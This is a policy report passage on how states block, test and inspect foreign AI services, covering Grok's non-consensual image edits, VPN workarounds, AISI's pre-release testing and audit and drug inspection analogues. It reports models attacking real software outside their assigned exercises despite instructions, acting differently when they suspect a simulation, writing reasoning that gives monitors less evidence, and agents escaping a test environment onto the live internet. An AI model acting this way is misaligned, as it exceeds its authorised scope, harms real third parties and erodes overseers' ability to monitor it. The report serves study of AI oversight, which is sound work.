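The next large wave of blocks was over images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In the first days of 2026, people on X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly or completely undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics saw as an attempt to charge for the abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after.

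On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. X also said it would geoblock the generation of such images, refusing requests from countries where the law forbids them. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after 22 days, once X had written to its government describing the new safeguards. Indonesia said it could block Grok again.

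Britain and the EU opened investigations instead of blocking Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, two days after Indonesia's block. The European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA on 26 January, by which time Grok was already back in Malaysia. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6 percent, far more than an outage in Malaysia could cost xAI. But neither regulator opened its case to stop the images that week. Each must first establish a breach, and the service stays up in the meantime.

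Indonesia and Malaysia cannot take sole credit for the change. X announced it while British ministers were publicly threatening action and on the day California's attorney general opened an inquiry. The two blocks probably mattered most because they showed that governments would act within days. They did not let the two states see how xAI's filter worked, although anyone with an account could test whether it refused a request. They were also incomplete, because X stayed online with Grok built into it. To cut off that version completely, the governments would have had to block X, as Brazil did in 2024 in a different dispute.

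### How a block works, and how people get around it

Network operators can block a service's domain name or its network address. With more elaborate equipment, they can also read the site's name at the start of an encrypted connection and block the connection. Blocking the domain name is the cheapest method, but it fails if a user's phone looks up the address through a foreign company. A virtual private network gets around all three methods unless the state also blocks such networks, as China tries to do.

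App stores assign people to a national store by the country of their account, so removing an app from the Italian store does not affect an Italian whose account is registered in France. Android phones can also install apps from outside the store. Because removal mostly affects new users, it is weak in an emergency. It is quite useful in the first weeks of a new service, when most potential users have not yet installed it, and South Korea acted in about the fourth week.

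Geoblocking is the most thorough method because the provider can refuse a country's users on its website, app and API. The provider usually estimates location from the internet address, which is how OpenAI knew whom to show its Italian welcome page. It can also check phone numbers and payment cards, or refuse connections from known VPNs. Sorting people by location is far easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. A determined user can still appear to be elsewhere, and how strict the block is depends on the provider's willingness to lose customers.

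National blocks are much better suited to protecting privacy and limiting mass abuse of the kind seen with Grok than to containing dangerous capabilities. Some people will get around a block, but most do not go to much trouble to use a chatbot, so a block can still reduce the number of Italians' conversations stored in China. It offers much less protection if the regulator fears that a few people will use a model to attack a hospital, because those few are the ones who will get around it.

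Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services entirely, partly to control information, while other states ban tools such as DeepSeek only on government devices, according to Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*. The narrower ban is easy to enforce because the state owns the devices, and it protects official secrets while still letting the public use the tools.

### Asking the app stores about "nudification" apps

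The EU has since banned systems for the kind of image generation seen with Grok. The ban, which took effect under the AI Act on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies may not sell or operate these systems in the EU, and breaches carry the Act's heaviest fines. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement and that individuals can also go directly to court.

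Many of these "nudification" apps come from small, obscure developers who might never respond to regulators. On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risks of such apps, including violence against women. It also asked what they had done to prevent the apps from spreading and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones.

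The Commission is in a stronger position than Berlin because it supervises the largest platforms directly and can fine them for failing to manage risks on their own services. It can ask Apple why its store still distributes a kind of app that the law now explicitly bans, without having to persuade Apple that a particular app is illegal. Apple and Google also have much more to lose in Europe than the developers do. The American law on TikTok used the same pressure, with penalties for stores that carried the app.

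The requests are only questions so far, and the Commission has not ordered any removals this way. Stores may also remove too much, since they lose little by rejecting a harmless photo editor. The draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could help if they make clear which editing tools remain legal. None of this affects someone who runs an image model on a home computer.

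### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, including R1, the model that made it famous. On 29 January 2025, the day DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, Microsoft began offering R1 on its cloud. An Italian company could have used R1 there, or on its own machines, without sending any data to DeepSeek. The Garante's order would not have applied, because DeepSeek would not have processed the company's data.

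If somebody else runs DeepSeek's model, users' data never reaches DeepSeek, which nearly solves the privacy problem the Garante objected to. For a regulator worried about what a model can do, however, other people running it is the problem, because there is no account to close. The state can still punish local misuse, tell licensed firms not to use the model, or press hosting sites to take it down, but after the model is published, each measure reaches only some of the copies.

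A state has to stop an open-weight model before the developer publishes it, while a single company holds the weights. For nearly every state, that company is abroad and has no duty to warn anyone of its plans. Once the weights are public, even a willing developer cannot comply with an order to halt the model.

### Checking that a company has stopped

A regulator can easily confirm that a company has blocked users in a country. The Garante's staff looked for DeepSeek in the app stores, tried the QR code on its website and opened the site. Confirming that a company has deleted a model is much harder, as Perez (2026) shows from American cases in *The Law of Stop*. Perez, a law professor, studies who has the power to halt a running system, on what evidence and with what proof.

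Besides the Everalbum settlement, Perez examines a later Federal Trade Commission order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The order required Rite Aid to delete everything derived from its face-recognition pictures and barred it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. In both cases the evidence of deletion is the company's own statement, made under penalty of perjury. Perez notes that a company can copy a model's weights quickly, and that further training can make a model derived from them hard to recognise. An agency that supervises a company continuously might learn to check for deletion, but a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise.

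A sworn statement is even less reliable when it comes from abroad. The threat of perjury works on a manager whom American prosecutors can charge, but a manager in Hangzhou who swears to the Garante that a database is gone takes a much smaller risk. South Korea could partly check DeepSeek's assurance that it had stopped sending Korean prompts to Volcano, because Korean phones send the data, but it could not have checked an assurance that Volcano had erased the old prompts. A state without access to the company's systems should therefore prefer orders whose results it can see from its own territory, such as a refused connection or a missing feature, and should not rely on promises of deletion.

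Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents from a public database. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing had stopped the system. The missing element was usually legal or institutional for harms involving information, money or society, which include most chatbot cases, and usually technical for AI agents and physical harms. This second finding is less reliable, because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent of cases, compared with about 80 percent for what had stopped a system. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents.

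Perez's survey of forty AI laws and other governance instruments found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None of them fully explained how authorities should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may run again. For restarts, he takes aviation as the model. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American regulators grounded the aircraft and later published the exact repairs each one needed before it could fly. The Garante's list of April 2023 was a modest version of this. Perez would also let authorities order emergency halts from infrastructure companies, such as cloud providers, and give supervisors and independent evaluators a right to see the evidence. Without that right, a foreign authority can set conditions for a restart but must rely on the developer's word that it has met them.

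### What a block costs a country's own users

Blocking a foreign chatbot first harms the regulator's own public. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools for getting around internet restrictions rose sharply. The results of a larger follow-up were more mixed. Experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, and less experienced ones briefly produced more.

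The quick recovery suggests that a short ban does little lasting economic harm, and also that many of the people the Garante wanted to protect soon found another way to use ChatGPT. That is a bad result for a privacy regulator, because someone who installs a free VPN to reach a chatbot may expose their browsing to a company that is less careful with it than OpenAI was.

A block would do more harm today than in 2023, because firms have since built chatbots into their customer service, software and accounts. But several good models are now available, so blocking one does less harm to a business that has planned for a substitute. After the block on Grok's image tool, Malaysians could still get almost everything it offered from other services.

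South Korea limited the disruption by letting people keep the DeepSeek app if they already had it, but DeepSeek kept transferring those users' data until it changed its practice on 10 April. A narrower order would often be better still. If regulators could have required DeepSeek to stop sending prompts to Volcano, or xAI to switch off one kind of image editing, nobody would have had to lose a chatbot. But only the provider can make such precise changes, so a state facing a company that will not respond has to choose between blocking the whole service and leaving it alone.

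## The UK AI Security Institute: testing foreign models by consent

Since early 2024, the United Kingdom has tested American AI models before their release, without any legal power to demand them. This lets the government examine the models, which blocking them would not. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs the tests. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, the institute tests systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and shares its findings with the companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards before a wide release. The article adds that the institute does not approve or ban models.

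### What each side gets

In April 2024, AISI agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, the two bodies tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. On its blog, AISI calls its work with OpenAI and Anthropic "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It expanded its cooperation with Google DeepMind through a memorandum on research in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Because the collaborations are voluntary, a developer that has shared one model can refuse to share the next.

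In return, developers get skilled testing from AISI, whose staff look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the company. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the aim was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In December 2025 the institute reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many subjects, had risen from minutes to several hours over several model generations. Developers did much of the work on safeguards themselves, so the increase doesn't show how much AISI contributed.

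Unlike private testers, the institute can use what the government knows about national security threats when it designs its tests, as AISI argued in October 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings also help companies make decisions about deployment. A company can also cite the tests as evidence that people outside its own staff have checked a model.

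AISI publishes its own accounts of many tests, including results that embarrass the developer. Developers also publish summaries of its findings in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, and it has found that recent ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the government waited for an open equivalent, it would therefore learn what a closed model could do some months after customers had started using it.

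### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and never made it generally available, so AISI could only have tested it with the company's help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes tests in which a model had to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at that level.

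Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, like the one that testers later gave Kimi K3. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and scores were still rising at that limit.

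The network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to them. AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Both versions had the same name, so anyone who had read only the April results would have underestimated the model by May.

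Anthropic, not AISI, decided to limit access to Mythos Preview to a few partners doing defensive work. In the system card, the company attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. It may have seen some of AISI's results by then, but AISI published its findings after the announcement.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. AISI tested it before the release, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. The institute contributed findings to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on whether the model stays within its assigned task and whether people could detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning.

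For the first, AISI gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real systems. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack software outside the exercise to solve it, as models had recently done in real incidents. Astra did so more often than its predecessors. The table gives the completed-attack rates from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and two results on Astra's reasoning from the system card.

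| What AISI measured | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model completed an attack outside the exercise | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve without writing down any reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Samples in which it obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 93% | 48% |

The older GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The first rate, 12 percent, is well below the 29.2 percent that AISI published later, probably because the two figures come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after an automated reply told it to use its best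 judgement.

The other two results in the table concern oversight. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its steps, and can control what it does write, gives a monitor less evidence. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors. It also warned that the maths result might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

In the test of outside attacks, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the live internet. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

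Even so, AISI's tests gave the public information that was missing from OpenAI's own. OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of the company's tests, Sol tried to exploit a decoy system outside its task in 59.6 percent of runs, while Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Sol did better than Astra. Both results may be right, since the situations differed, but someone who saw only OpenAI's tests would have thought the problem nearly solved.

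### What access amounts to

AISI gets much more access than an ordinary customer, including models before release and versions with safeguards switched off. For at least some of the Astra tests, it could read the model's raw reasoning, since it reports on what that reasoning contained. It has also tested the internal monitors developers use to watch their own models, according to the summaries on its blog.

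AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could oversee Astra during long tasks, and said the short testing period had limited the depth of its analysis. OpenAI's interface did not always supply summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80 percent were missing in long simulated cyber runs. These gaps also affected AISI's own precautions, because it plans to monitor models during cyber tests by reading those summaries.

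OpenAI did not state how many days the institute had for testing. Apollo Research, a private organisation that also tests models for deception, had three days and could see Astra's reasoning on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing was so short and the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

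OpenAI alone decided whether Astra was ready. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal safeguards report, of which OpenAI published only a summary, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI knew of AISI's findings by the day of release, when it published them in the card. It also launched a system that monitors customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour, but it attributes this to its experience of running the model internally, not to AISI. The findings therefore do not appear to have delayed the release, and it is hard to show that they changed it.

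AISI's fuller account came out on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Its report on the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came after release, on 1 December, when the model had been on sale for two weeks. AISI said the model had solved its hardest simulated network in a little over five hours. The institute had spent five months building the test, and the model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

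The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, saw the results before the public did. The National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge British organisations to reassess their defences and take old systems offline. Such warnings may be the most practical benefit of the arrangement for a state that cannot stop a release. A British hospital can patch its computers whether or not OpenAI listens to AISI, though a warning before the model went on sale would have been better.

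### When a developer says no

In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites people who told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government and within the institute. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models, but it could not require the company to submit this one.

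Even a willing developer chooses which version the institute tests, when, and for how long, and the institute cannot easily confirm that customers later use the same version. The developer can also provide a strong model late, as the unfinished Astra tests show, and still launch on schedule. Developers can do all this without bad faith, since companies race to release models and testing takes engineers' time.

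A developer may also have reasonable doubts about the tester. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations got out onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations. In its technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AISI counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs and says the attempts failed and, to its knowledge, did no real harm. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

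Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI used, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. A version with fewer restrictions allows a better test but does more damage if it escapes. AISI published an update on its security on 1 October, including the work it still had to do. Connecting the incident with Anthropic's refusal six weeks later would be a guess, but any company deciding whether to lend an unrestricted model would take the incident into account.

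### The American order and the institute

The home state can also interrupt the arrangement. The American order of 12 June, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, at first made no exception for allies, so its wording covered British officials as well as British customers. The July incident shows that AISI had access to Mythos 5 within four weeks of the controls ending on 30 June.

What happened between those dates is unclear. AISI might have used a separate connection that stayed open when Anthropic shut out its customers, or it might not have been testing either model in those weeks. There is good evidence that AISI did not lose access for long, and no evidence that it lost access at all. In July, AISI already had access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over which foreign partners could return to it.

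This probably reflects AISI's close relationship with the American testing body, with which it assessed Kimi K3 the same month. Other countries could not count on the same treatment. The international network of government institutes includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States (AISI, 2026). It has so far produced shared guidance on how to test. AISI's May agreement with the Australian institute covers best practice and research findings. A country that developers do not invite to test their models would benefit more from a promise to share access, like the one in the British-American agreement of 2024.

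### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, which the Australian parliamentary committee also recommends, could solve several of these problems. Evaluators already inside a company would not need to wait for it to send them a version a few days before launch. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

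There is little sign yet of what the promises have produced. As of 26 October, AISI's blog had no post about placing its staff in either company, though on 12 October AISI set out the safety practices it considers most urgent and how it would work with industry on them. The companies may be negotiating in private or may prefer other evaluators. A company that can withhold a model from AISI can also end an embedded evaluator's stay or keep them off a project, unless a contract or law prevents it. The evaluators would need written terms on what they may see, whom they may tell and what happens if the company asks them to leave.

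### Consent or a legal right

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that it has worked quickly. Between July and December, AISI tested at least four leading American models with safeguards off. The EU, which gained the power to compel evaluations under Article 92 of its AI Act in August, had not announced one, though the comparison somewhat favours Britain because the EU's power was new. Good testing needs help from the developer's engineers, and companies are more likely to help a body that cannot fine them. Under a legal duty, a company's lawyers might hand over only what the statute listed.

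A British statute also could not override American law. If Washington required a licence to share a model with foreigners, a developer could not obey both governments, and it would surely obey the American one, which can prosecute its managers. The UK has about 70 million people, far fewer than the EU, so a company that disliked the duty could launch there later or not at all.

The case for a legal right to test models starts with Mythos 5.1. Consent fails when a developer has something to hide or is in a hurry, which is when the government most needs to test its model. It also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave AISI time and a less restricted model, and the testing led to headlines about Astra's attacks. A rival that refuses testing can avoid both the effort and the publicity. Requiring every developer that sells in Britain to allow testing would remove that advantage.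 The law could also set a minimum testing period and require companies to disclose any later changes to the model.

Ministers could combine the two by keeping the present agreements and adding a right that AISI could use only when a company refuses a test or cuts one short. Another body should impose any penalty, so that companies could still speak freely to the testers. This would not solve the conflict with American law. Burnham wants a global agreement on AI and has promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. An agreement would help AISI only if it committed the United States to letting allied institutes test American models.

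AISI could improve the arrangement without a statute or treaty by publishing which models it asked to test, how many days it was given and which requests developers refused. The public learned of Anthropic's refusal only because people familiar with the matter spoke to a newspaper.

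## Inspection abroad in other fields: Chinese audit firms and foreign drug factories

When Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing, the British institute had nothing to withhold in return. American regulators in two older fields can withhold access to the American market. A foreign company can lose its listing on American stock exchanges if its auditor cannot be inspected, and a foreign drug factory can lose its American customers if it turns inspectors away.

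### Why American inspectors could not read Chinese audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits and, without repeating them, read the work papers, the auditors' record of what they checked, to see whether the evidence supports the firm's opinion.

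A foreign accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it audits a US-listed company, and then accept inspection. Caixin Global's *China Must Reform How It Supervises Auditors* (2019) explains that a firm that fails to meet these requirements can lose its licence, and its clients must then hire another auditor or risk losing their listing. On this basis the PCAOB reached agreements to inspect alongside local regulators in France, Germany, Japan and most other large markets. By 2022, according to the SEC (the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB), more than 50 jurisdictions complied with the inspection rules, and only China and Hong Kong did not.

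The Chinese government objected on grounds of secrecy and sovereignty. Rules from 2009 required audit work papers for companies listed overseas to stay in China, partly because they might contain state secrets. A revised securities law, in force since March 2020, barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and firms from sending them securities documents without official approval. An auditor in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by obeying the PCAOB.

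Pressure on the firms achieved little. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding work papers, and in 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month ban. The firms settled in 2015, with four paying $500,000 each, and kept their clients. Negotiation with Beijing was also slow. In July 2011 the PCAOB's chairman announced "accelerated efforts" towards an agreement, the Journal of Accountancy reported, but inspectors still lacked full access nine years later.

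The PCAOB could in theory have deregistered every Chinese audit firm it could not inspect. That would have left well over a hundred listed companies without an auditor and hurt the American investors who owned their shares, which is probably why Chinese officials did not expect it.

### A trading ban that left little to discretion

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, made the threat believable. Earlier that year, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, had admitted that staff invented about $310 million of sales.

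Under the Act, the PCAOB must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from completely inspecting or investigating a jurisdiction's audit firms. If so, the SEC must require the companies that use those firms to make extra disclosures in their annual reports. After three consecutive years of such determinations, the SEC must ban trading in the companies' shares. These rules apply even if a company and its auditor are willing to cooperate. The law thus penalized Chinese companies for Beijing's refusal because they had far more influence there than the PCAOB did.

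The PCAOB made its determinations in December 2021. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* reports that they covered 35 firms from mainland China and 28 from Hong Kong. Only 15 of the registered firms had signed audit reports for listed companies in the preceding 13 months, but those 191 companies had a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion, according to the PCAOB. Trading bans could have begun in 2024.

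### Eight audits in Hong Kong

On 26 August 2022, twenty months after the Act became law, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and its finance ministry. The board had set three tests of complete access, which a PCAOB (2022) fact sheet lists:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect and which possible violations to investigate.
- Inspectors see complete work papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep what they need.
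- Inspectors can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The board then tested the agreement before relying on it. More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September, inspecting KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They learned the most by deliberately requesting what Beijing had previously refused, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. Neither the firms nor the authorities knew the selections until after the signing. The inspectors started with five audits and added three, one of them because a firm disclosed something new on the first day. To test whether they could take papers away, they asked for two batches of documents, and Chinese officials met both deadlines.

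The Chinese regulator still had a role, arranging for witnesses to appear and passing on documents. In its own account of the agreement, it said Chinese officials would take part in interviews and testimony. Each government could therefore describe the arrangement at home as compatible with its law. Doing the work in Hong Kong probably helped too, because American inspectors could read a mainland firm's papers without working on the mainland.

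On 15 December 2022 the board cancelled its determinations, sparing about 200 companies a possible delisting. The SEC complained that day, in *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China and Hong Kong* (2022), that compliance had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". Later that month Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so a new refusal to allow inspections would lead to a ban sooner.

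Two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and thin trading, but their departure put some of the most sensitive future audits out of inspectors' reach and may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to sign.

### What the inspectors found, and whether access has held

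In its first reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and three of the four PwC ones, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work on a company's accounts or financial controls. These results may not be typical of Chinese audits, because eight is a small sample and inspectors look for risky audits. The board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar findings. The reports show that the inspectors were free to reach embarrassing conclusions. The two firms had 40 percent of the market for audits of US-listed companies by mainland and Hong Kong firms, and the board expected its inspections to cover firms with 99 percent of that market by the end of the year.

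In November 2023, the PCAOB imposed penalties totaling $7.9 million. Two PwC affiliates agreed to pay $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training exams between 2018 and 2020. The cheating involved more than 1,000 people in Hong Kong alone, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Sanctions China- and Hong Kong-Based Firms for Violations*. A smaller firm, Shandong Haoxin, and four of its staff paid $940,000 for violations that included a false audit report on Gridsum, a data company, as Thomson Reuters reported. The PCAOB had never previously fined a China-based firm more than $50,000, according to DLA Piper (2023). With access, the board could also punish a false statement, though most of the money was for exam cheating. The board would have found it hard to collect such large sums from firms in Shandong without the threat to their American business.

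As far as public evidence shows, access has held. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no determinations in effect and notes that the board must reconsider at least once a year whether to issue one. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the Chinese regulator in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls this the first trip to the mainland by a head of the American board, four years after the agreement, and reports that the Americans see continued complete access as the key to cooperation.

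The arrangement has two weak spots. First, work can move to firms the PCAOB doesn't inspect. In December 2025 it penalised an American auditor for, among other things, failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China. Second, the US government may take away the access to American capital markets that keeps China cooperative, and a company that expects to lose its listing anyway has no reason to want its auditor inspected. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC in July to restrict that access for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

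### Foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more direct form of the same power. It inspects factories that make medicines for Americans, wherever they are, but it has no right to enter a plant in Gujarat by force. In 2012 Congress addressed this by expanding the definition of an adulterated drug to include any drug made in a factory whose owner or operator "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA may refuse entry to any import that appears to be adulterated, so it can turn a shipment away without finding anything wrong with the drugs themselves.

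The FDA's guidance defines refusing an inspection broadly. A plant may not put off an agreed date without a good reason, stop inspectors from copying records, or send its workers home and claim that it is not producing anything that day. Without a court hearing, the FDA puts companies that refuse on an import alert, a list that lets border staff detain their products without examining them. The goods wait at the port until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

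An import alert can cover a whole product range. In 2008 the FDA stopped imports of more than 30 generic drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants after finding poor manufacturing practices there. A former employee had also told the agency that the company was inventing test results. The inspections and the whistleblower supplied evidence that Ranbaxy's own paperwork would not have contained. The import ban took effect immediately, but it was almost five years before Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty, in 2013, to felonies that included making false statements to the FDA, and the company paid $500 million.

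The FDA says it carries out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year and 12,000 domestic ones, covering food and medical devices as well as drugs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that about a third of foreign drug plants might never have had an FDA inspection, down from 64 percent in 2010. In 2019 the GAO reported that foreign plants could get as much as twelve weeks' notice, while American ones usually got none. That is enough time to clean up a factory and falsify its laboratory records. Inspectors also sometimes relied on the company's own employees to translate. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad, and that even with advance notice it already found serious problems more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones.

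The FDA carried out three foreign inspections between March and October 2020, during the pandemic, compared with hundreds in the same months of earlier years. It asked many plants for records instead. The Associated Press found in September 2024 that about 2,000 plants were overdue for a routine inspection, about 340 of them in India and China. The FDA also needs the host state to let its staff in. China held up visas for additional inspectors until Joe Biden, then vice president, raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013.

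The worst weakness is that Americans need the drugs. Intas, an Indian company, made about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug. In late 2022, inspectors found its employees destroying quality records. Production stopped, and hospitals ran short within months. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had exempted some 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 foreign factories, often to prevent shortages. Each exemption may have been sensible, since a patient may be better off with a drug of doubtful quality than with none. But a manufacturer that supplies half the market can guess that a ban would exempt some of its drugs.

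### Whether the method would work on an AI developer

The audit and drug inspection regimes both offer foreign companies something they want, set a known penalty for refusing inspection and let the inspector choose what to see, so neither depends on companies liking inspection. Both also need the host state to agree, or at least not interfere. An AI version would need all of these things, and the host state's agreement or non-interference could be the hardest to get.

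In the audit case, the Chinese government was the obstacle. With American AI it could be the US government, since the deemed-export rule might apply to foreign examiners. A developer might want to admit Australian examiners but be legally barred from doing so. Congress responded to the audit problem by penalising companies for their government's position, whatever the companies themselves wanted. Australia could similarly bar the sale of any frontier model that its examiners, or ones it trusts, cannot fully test. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a reason to lobby the US government for a licence to admit the examiners. The US government might retaliate instead, and it could do more to Australia than China was willing to do to the United States over audits.

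The speed at which AI models change is a more technical problem. The work papers for a 2021 audit don't change, and a factory usually makes the same tablet from one month to the next. An AI model can change within a month under the same name, as Claude Mythos Preview did, so an inspection could be out of date before the report was written. The FDA's inspectors face a milder version of this problem because they cannot test every batch. They examine the plant's procedures and laboratory records to judge whether the plant would catch a bad batch itself.

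An AI examiner could likewise check which version the developer tested, compare its internal results with its published safety report, and search its records for undisclosed incidents. Such records remain useful after the model has been replaced, but they will not show how dangerous the newest model is, so the examiner would still have to test it. The examiner should choose the records and the version, rather than leaving the choice to the developer as Britain does.

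The PCAOB's method may suit a state with few AI specialists even better. The PCAOB checked a market worth $1.9 trillion by reading a sample of other people's audits. A state could register private evaluators, let them do most of the testing, and inspect some of their work. That would require a profession of AI evaluators with common standards and enough time inside the companies. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that such a profession is far off.

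Secrecy is less of an obstacle than developers may claim. Audit papers held company secrets too, and the Chinese government thought some held state secrets. The inspectors mostly read them on site and copied what they needed to support their findings. Weights are more dangerous to copy because a thief can use them immediately, but an examiner rarely needs to take them away. The examiner could run the tests on the developer's own machines and keep only the results, which would protect the trade secret.

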